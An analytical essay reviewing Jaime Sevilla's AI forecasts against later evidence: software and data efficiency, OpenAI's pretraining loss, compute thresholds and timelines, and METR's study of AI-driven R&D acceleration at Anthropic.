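Ho's best guess is that software progress, including better data, runs at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the earlier estimates, this one is meant to cover all stages of training. With compute growing 4× a year, effective compute would grow 40× a year, four times the rate that Sevilla's figures imply. But it would grow 8× a year at the low end of Ho's interval and 200× at the high end, so it is hard to base a forecast on the middle value.

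Ho himself finds the figure of 10× a year suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later one should be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho therefore thinks much of it comes from better data, and that scale-dependent algorithms are also important. He admits neither explanation quite accounts for the numbers.

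Patel and Han tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset, then trained different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

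These models were tiny, though, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on low-quality data. They also think much of the work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They therefore consider efficiency the wrong measure of its value.

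If data does drive most of the gain, Sevilla's second and third takeaways are more closely linked than he made them sound. He treated a shortage of text as a problem that better methods would help solve. But some of what researchers had measured as better methods was better text, and that kind of progress could slow for the same reason that datasets stop growing.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released some rare evidence from inside a frontier lab. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He states the loss as log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute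 it. For each token in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

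Some of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier line is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between the two, but nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining, especially from teaching models to reason. The measure does not capture this kind of progress at all. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

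The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can shift the average. Broader measures of ability have no matching bend in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss hardly changes.

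Even if the bend is real, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, readers can't separate the effects of larger runs, better data and better methods.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. By this account OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI also had compute to spare, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for at least one more large run. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that it is the explanation to beat. If it is right,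 the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic gives it some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll's summary of METR's analysis, but the change is less marked, because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

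## What did the trends imply about when AI becomes transformative?

Trends in compute and efficiency give a date for transformative AI only if someone can say how much is enough. The forecasting models that Sevilla describes to Hear This Idea project the compute of the largest training runs, multiply it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and compare the result with a threshold. AI becomes transformative in the first year t for which

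C(t) × A(t) ≥ T

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency gain since a starting year, and T is the compute that transformative AI would take with that year's methods. Nobody knows T, so forecasters spread their belief over many values. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of that spread below the effective compute of the year.

Sevilla's 2023 figures imply that effective compute was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, an error of one order of magnitude in T moves the date by a year. Once growth slows to tenfold every five years, the same error moves it by five years. Estimates of T differ by much more than one order of magnitude.

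### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated T using biological anchors. One of them, based on a human lifetime, is the compute a machine would need to process as much data as a person takes in between birth and adulthood. Sevilla's "naive" projection reached that amount near the end of the 2020s.

Another anchor is the compute it would take to rerun human evolution. Sevilla told AXRP in 2024 that Cotra put this at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that 10⁴² or 10⁴³ might be safer if the first run was lucky. In 2023 he projected that compute would reach this anchor between 2070 and 2080, but he said he had little or no trust in an extrapolation that long.

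He also raised what he called a very obvious objection to the lifetime anchor: people don't start from zero. Their genes carry information that evolution accumulated, and they learn from their culture what earlier generations had to work out. A rough calculation suggests that this matters a great deal. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an often-used guess, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in 18 years. GPT-4 took about 35 times as much compute to train and did not set off an industrial revolution. A date near 2030 therefore already assumes that machines learn much less efficiently than children do, and how much less is a guess.

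The evolution estimate is too high, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Sevilla uses it as a ceiling because a developer with 10⁴⁰ FLOP could in principle repeat the whole process, and probably do better, so any remaining obstacle would be technique rather than compute. But the ceiling is about 16 orders of magnitude above the raw lifetime figure.

This is why Sevilla called the threshold the weakest part of the models and hoped Epoch would improve on it. Epoch's attempt, the "Direct Approach", uses a language model's loss to work out how much text the model could write before a reader could tell it from a person's. A convincing tweet takes less compute than a convincing scientific paper. AXRP's host Daniel Filan summarised the method's estimate as between 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP for AI roughly as smart as people. Sevilla regards the estimate as an upper bound, because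 writing something useful is easier than imitating a person perfectly. He also warned against taking the numbers very seriously.

### The 2023 forecast

Sevilla said his timelines were "quite anchored" on existing models, above all Cotra's, which had a median of around 2050. His main criticism was that her model ignored the effects of AI that could do some tasks but not all. He thought such systems would speed up research and attract investment, so he expected transformative AI somewhat sooner. The transcript gives his median as "somewhere between 2043", which may be a range with one end missing. He said timelines within Epoch ranged from about 12 years to 100, or from 2035 to 2123.

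He also estimated takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from doing some economically useful work to doing nearly all of it. He guessed that five to ten years would pass between AI that can do 20% of the tasks people perform remotely and AI that can do all of them, though he had not ruled out a faster takeoff. If 2043 marks the end of that period, AI would reach 20% between 2033 and 2038. Sevilla cared about the length of the period because researchers could use it to experiment on precursors of very powerful systems and learn how to make them safe. When Moorhouse asked what might make takeoff faster, Sevilla told him to wait a couple of months for Epoch's work on the question.

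### Later forecasts

By 2024 Sevilla had stopped favouring any particular compute threshold. He told AXRP that AI able to work alongside people would probably take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which developers had nearly reached, and less than 10⁴⁰. He spread his probability roughly evenly between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶, with about 10% on each order of magnitude and a median of 10³¹. He expected training runs to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, which gave about a 30% chance that they would be big enough.

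Sevilla reached the same number, 10³¹ FLOP, by another route in September 2025, on an Epoch AI podcast about the next 15 years with Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends. (The transcript leaves most of the speakers unlabelled, so readers have to infer who is talking from context.) He called his method "very crude". He thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would produce something very impressive, as far beyond the models of 2025 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. But he expected it to still fail at some mental work, such as keeping track of a strategic situation or staying coherent over a long task. He guessed that this work would require a further step about half as large, or 100 times the compute, which he thought would come by 2034.

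Sevilla's most likely date for AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person was 2034. Edelman said 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla's date is a mode, the single most likely year, which is why it looks much earlier than the median he gave Moorhouse. He put his new median "potentially a decade later" because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. That would be about 2044, so his median had hardly moved in two and a half years, although the two forecasts describe slightly different events.

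In the podcast, Sevilla also made a prediction that came true early. He thought that by the end of the decade AI would most likely have done the bulk of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people pointing it in the right direction. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, but said it might be a different one. Edelman apparently "would not be that surprised" to see AI solve it within five years. A proof made with AI came in November 2026, after 14 months.

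The proof suggests that the two were, if anything, too cautious about mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about 2034. Edelman expected progress in mathematics because a proof can be checked and the work mostly involves one person thinking very hard. Neither is true of the tasks Sevilla expected to be automated last.

### From compute to abilities

All these forecasts assume that more compute brings more ability in a way people can anticipate. Sevilla's defence, which he illustrated with an image classifier, was that many sudden jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring and vanish under a finer measure. The same thing happens with long tasks. If a task has k steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

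chance of finishing = pᵏ

For a task of 50 steps, raising p from 90% to 95% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 8% to 61%. The model improved steadily, but anyone who tested only whether it finished the task would have seen little progress and then a sudden jump.

A critic can accept all of this and reply that people pay for finished tasks. An employer has no use for a program that is 95% reliable at each of 50 steps, so the jump is economically real. Someone could predict the jump from the smooth curve only if they knew beforehand which p to measure and how many steps the job involved. Sevilla partly conceded this in 2024, when he called it a "huge open question" what a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would be able to do. His colleague David Owen had reviewed attempts to rank tasks by how easily AI could automate them, and found that they all disagreed.

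Researchers have since built better measures. METR uses pass/fail results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The trend is fairly smooth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, the horizon grew about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year afterward. Growth in Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also sped up, from 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering to 14 a year after reasoning models arrived.

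Both trends are smooth enough to extrapolate, but a forecaster in 2023 could not have used either to predict that the slope was about to double or triple. The forum post predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow so fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

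### Scratchpads and terminals

The bend in Epoch's index has a lot to do with scratchpads and programming terminals, the two fixes Sevilla had guessed at for the transformer's short memory and weak arithmetic. Moorhouse pointed out that people have the same limits. He could not add eight-digit numbers in his head either, but he could on paper.

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to add two numbers without writing out the working, some numbers will be too long for it. As Sevilla put it, there is "some loop missing". Writing out the working supplies that loop, because adding each column takes only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are, and the model can read the carry from what it has just written. Reasoning models work this way on all kinds of problems. Agents, which are models that act through software over many steps, can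 also use a terminal to do the sum in Python, or to save a plan to a file and read it later.

Sevilla therefore picked the right fixes, and they did not require replacing the transformer. The limits remain, since a model can still read only so much at a time, and an agent that saves poor notes will lose track of what it is doing. The intermediate writing also uses compute.

### Training and running a model

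This cost bears on another of Sevilla's arguments, about what happens once somebody has trained a very powerful system. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Writing one token takes only the forward pass, about 2 × parameters. Dividing one by the other gives

training cost ÷ cost of one token ≈ 3 × training tokens

so a run on a trillion tokens costs about three trillion times as much as one token of output. Sevilla said a trillion times, which is close enough. He inferred that society would get powerful systems very soon after their first demonstrations. Moorhouse had suggested that cheap running costs would also make a model more worth stealing.

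The ratio is correct, but a popular model generates many tokens. A model trained on one trillion tokens uses as much compute generating three trillion tokens as it used in training. Sevilla told AXRP in 2024 that OpenAI was producing about 100 billion tokens a day, which would add up to three trillion in a month. At that rate, a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, the dataset size he gave as typical of the largest models by then, would take about four years to match its training compute.

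Demand then grew enormously. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8× in the first part of 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of tokens, but it probably could not have risen that fast without far more use.

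Reasoning also changes the calculation. On an earlier Epoch AI podcast, Besiroglu recalled Epoch's estimate that using 100 times more compute to answer a question could improve a model about as much as ten times more pretraining compute. A lab can therefore demonstrate an ability by spending more compute on each answer before it can afford to offer that ability to everyone. Sevilla was right that people would get new models quickly, and in the 2025 podcast he and Edelman agreed that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast. But even if each token is cheap, a lab that wants to replace millions of workers needs enough chips to run their AI replacements.

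### Four feedback loops

Sevilla expected transformative AI earlier than Cotra did because he thought AI would help to produce more AI. He had four feedback loops in mind. AI's success attracts investment, and AI helps researchers find better algorithms. It also makes the economy bigger, which leaves more money to spend on AI, and it helps to design and manufacture better chips.

Todd's revenue figures suggest that the investment loop was running by 2026. In the 2025 podcast, Edelman proposed a rule of thumb that investors will put about ten times a field's revenue into it each year, so if revenue triples, investment can triple too.

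Economic growth should respond more slowly. Sevilla's rule is that automating 1% of people's tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. He and Edelman estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that could be done entirely remotely. If AI took over these tasks across a decade, annual growth would rise from the usual 2% to about 5% under this rule. Sevilla said growth might reach 10%, which would require AI to take over the tasks in about four years by the same rule. He thought growth above 10% would require robots, which take time to build.

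He expected the algorithm loop to start first, because AI is good at coding and labs would use it on their own work, and he expected chipmakers to follow. The effect depends largely on whether research is short of ideas or of compute to test them. He told AXRP that AI can help even when compute is the constraint, because a lab that can run only ten experiments gains a lot from a system that can tell which ideas are likely to fail. But in 2025 he still thought algorithmic progress was tied very closely to compute and would slow down when compute growth did.

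### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the algorithm loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, over 11 weeks, a small team examined the company's internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote the report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as saying that the company had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the two years up to October 2025.

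METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3, measured against March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the company's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, had warned that Anthropic may optimise harder for its internal benchmarks, which would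 inflate its scores. METR said that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, not to messier work.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR still told readers that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

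Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it implies a startling change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply the entire speed-up. Let c and a be the yearly growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude. Doubling c + a while c stays fixed means multiplying a by

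2 + c/a

Cotra puts this factor at 2 to 3, allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up. (Sevilla's 2023 figures, 0.6 and 0.4, would give 3.5.) She then assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Her range is four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12×.

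Cotra writes that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her old model, which had a median of 2050, left out the help that AI could give to research before becoming transformative, and Sevilla criticized it for that omission. That help is now Cotra's main reason for expecting such rapid progress.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, is less sure. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought, but his view of the second has changed little. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, and so against a strict reading of what Sevilla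 said in 2025. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and many better algorithms may appear only at larger scale. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

METR reported that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, which is a reason for some patience. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

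Forecasters outside the labs gave much later dates than Cotra's extrapolation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's study, but a doubling of progress on well-specified tasks at one company would not by itself meet so broad a standard. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so anyone who doubts that would have a later median.
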